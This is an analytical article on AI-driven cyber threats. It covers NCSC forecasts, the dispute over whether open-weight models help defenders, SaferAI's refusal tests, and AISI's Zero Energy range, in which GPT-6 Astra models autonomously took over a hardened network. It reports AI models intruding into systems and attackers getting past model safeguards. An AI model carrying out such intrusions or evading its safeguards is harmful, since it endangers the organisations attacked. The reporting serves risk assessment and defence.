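| Expected by 2028 | NCSC's term | Probability |
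|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure | Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations to pursue their aims | Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in outdated technology on a large scale | Likely | 55 to 75% |

The forecast about outdated technology appears in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, RUSI's account of Horne's lecture at the defence think tank. By late November, the forecast already looked cautious. Artex users were attacking forgotten systems in several countries, and CISA had dealt with numerous such incidents. Chinese and North Korean groups were also using Artex, although a few reported campaigns are not enough to show that they used it routinely.

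A single ransomware attack anywhere in Britain's critical infrastructure would fulfil the ransomware forecast, even if it caused no power cuts. The forecast doesn't predict a disaster of the kind Wiblin described. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the annual review, AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing what they want. Most of the NCSC's forecasts therefore fit Lambert's idea of an acceleration better than they fit Wiblin's prediction, though an acceleration can still overwhelm organisations that were only just coping.

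### What open models do for defenders

Lambert thinks open models help balance attack and defence. The best-known example is Hugging Face, which used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system built to stop one attack can then stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

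Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, called that overstated and said the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". His main objection was that a ransomware group can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't change its defences that fast. SaferAI had tested how the models responded to dangerous requests. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the test.

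SaferAI's result supports both men. It shows that the safeguards on Opus 4.7 would hinder a criminal, and why Hugging Face, which needed to analyse an attack at once, turned to a model without such safeguards.

Delangue's argument works best for defences that one organisation can build and many can share. A security company could use an open model to recognise a new attack, then protect all its customers the same afternoon. But if the weakness in Papadatos's hospital is an old machine that nobody dares to update, free access to a better model won't replace the machine. Hospitals also have fewer people to run such a model than technology companies do.

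Some open models may favour defenders by design. The networking company Cisco released Antares, a group of open-weight models that search code for flaws. Attackers can use them to find flaws too, but would still need another way to write the exploit. GLM-5.3 can both find flaws and write exploits, so it is harder to argue that its release favours defenders. There is no public count of the attacks that open models have stopped, and nobody knows how many they have made possible, so both sides of the dispute rely on examples.

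### Zero Energy and the new frontier

Frontier models improved again while attackers were using cheap models on badly protected systems. On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy, unlike earlier ranges such as The Last Ones, has no weak route planted by the testers for models to find.

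The range imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps and that the NCSC helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, with protections that many real companies lack. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section without any guidance from AISI on how to do so.

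| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the tests at the first attempt (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that contrasting the five hours with the five months, as some coverage did, compares solving a test with building one. AISI published no time for human attackers.

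How the models succeeded may matter more than how quickly they did. They formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had never seen a model do this in its ranges. The Astra models did some of their own research, whereas the agents in the Taiwan attack had searched published research for methods that might work.

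AISI also listed several reasons not to treat the range as a real company:

- It had automated protection but no security team to notice the attack and respond.
- AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. They effectively began as intruders with a foothold.
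- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. That gave the models less to search through but also fewer easy ways in.

Twelve successes in 12 runs make it very likely that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve this range at least three times in four. All 12 runs used the same range, however, so a single weakness in its design could explain every success. AISI plans a new version with separate tests for breaking in from outside and for spreading from a foothold. It also called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget, a better framework or a skilled person's guidance could improve them.

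The results bear on whether a model has reached Critical, the highest level on OpenAI's scale for cyber risk. OpenAI says a model reaches it by developing working zero-days for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support a Critical rating under the second criterion. However, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible if Irregular's targets were better protected than Zero Energy, which had some of its protections turned off. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, so the rating depends partly on which targets the testers use.

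AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Ordinary customers get the models with safeguards on. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and reserves a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 for approved security specialists. An attacker might still get past these measures, as others did with earlier models, but there is no public evidence that anyone has used an Astra model for an attack like the one on Zero Energy.

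The distance between this test and the attacks that organisations were actually facing was large:

| | Common AI attacks, autumn 2026 | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Often a cheap open-weight one, such as DeepSeek Flash | A frontier model without safeguards |
| Way in | Weak passwords, forgotten systems, known flaws | A route that the testers hadn't planted |
| Method | Familiar techniques, applied quickly and to many targets | Original research and new tools |
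| Defenders | Present, but often too slow | Automated protection only |

On the day AISI published, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It didn't think the test proved that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could get into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of the government's security standards. Such attacks would probably be detectable, but detection helps only if someone responds in time. The NCSC told organisations that any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

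The forecast was that open-weight models would reach a comparable level during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so that lag would put an open-weight equivalent between mid-March and mid-May. Counting from the earlier GPT-6 Astra would give earlier dates. But open-weight models have been slower to catch up on long attacks than on short tasks, and Irregular's results for GLM-5.3 suggested a lag of about eight months, which would put the equivalent around mid-July.

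The NCSC wanted organisations to use the time to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, replace old ones that nobody can update or monitor, and install fixes on the rest within hours rather than days. That schedule leaves little time to test the fixes, and Chismon had warned in September about fixes that break the systems they are meant to protect. Disconnecting a system largely avoids this problem, because an attacker on the internet can no longer reach it directly, so its owner has more time to test the fix.
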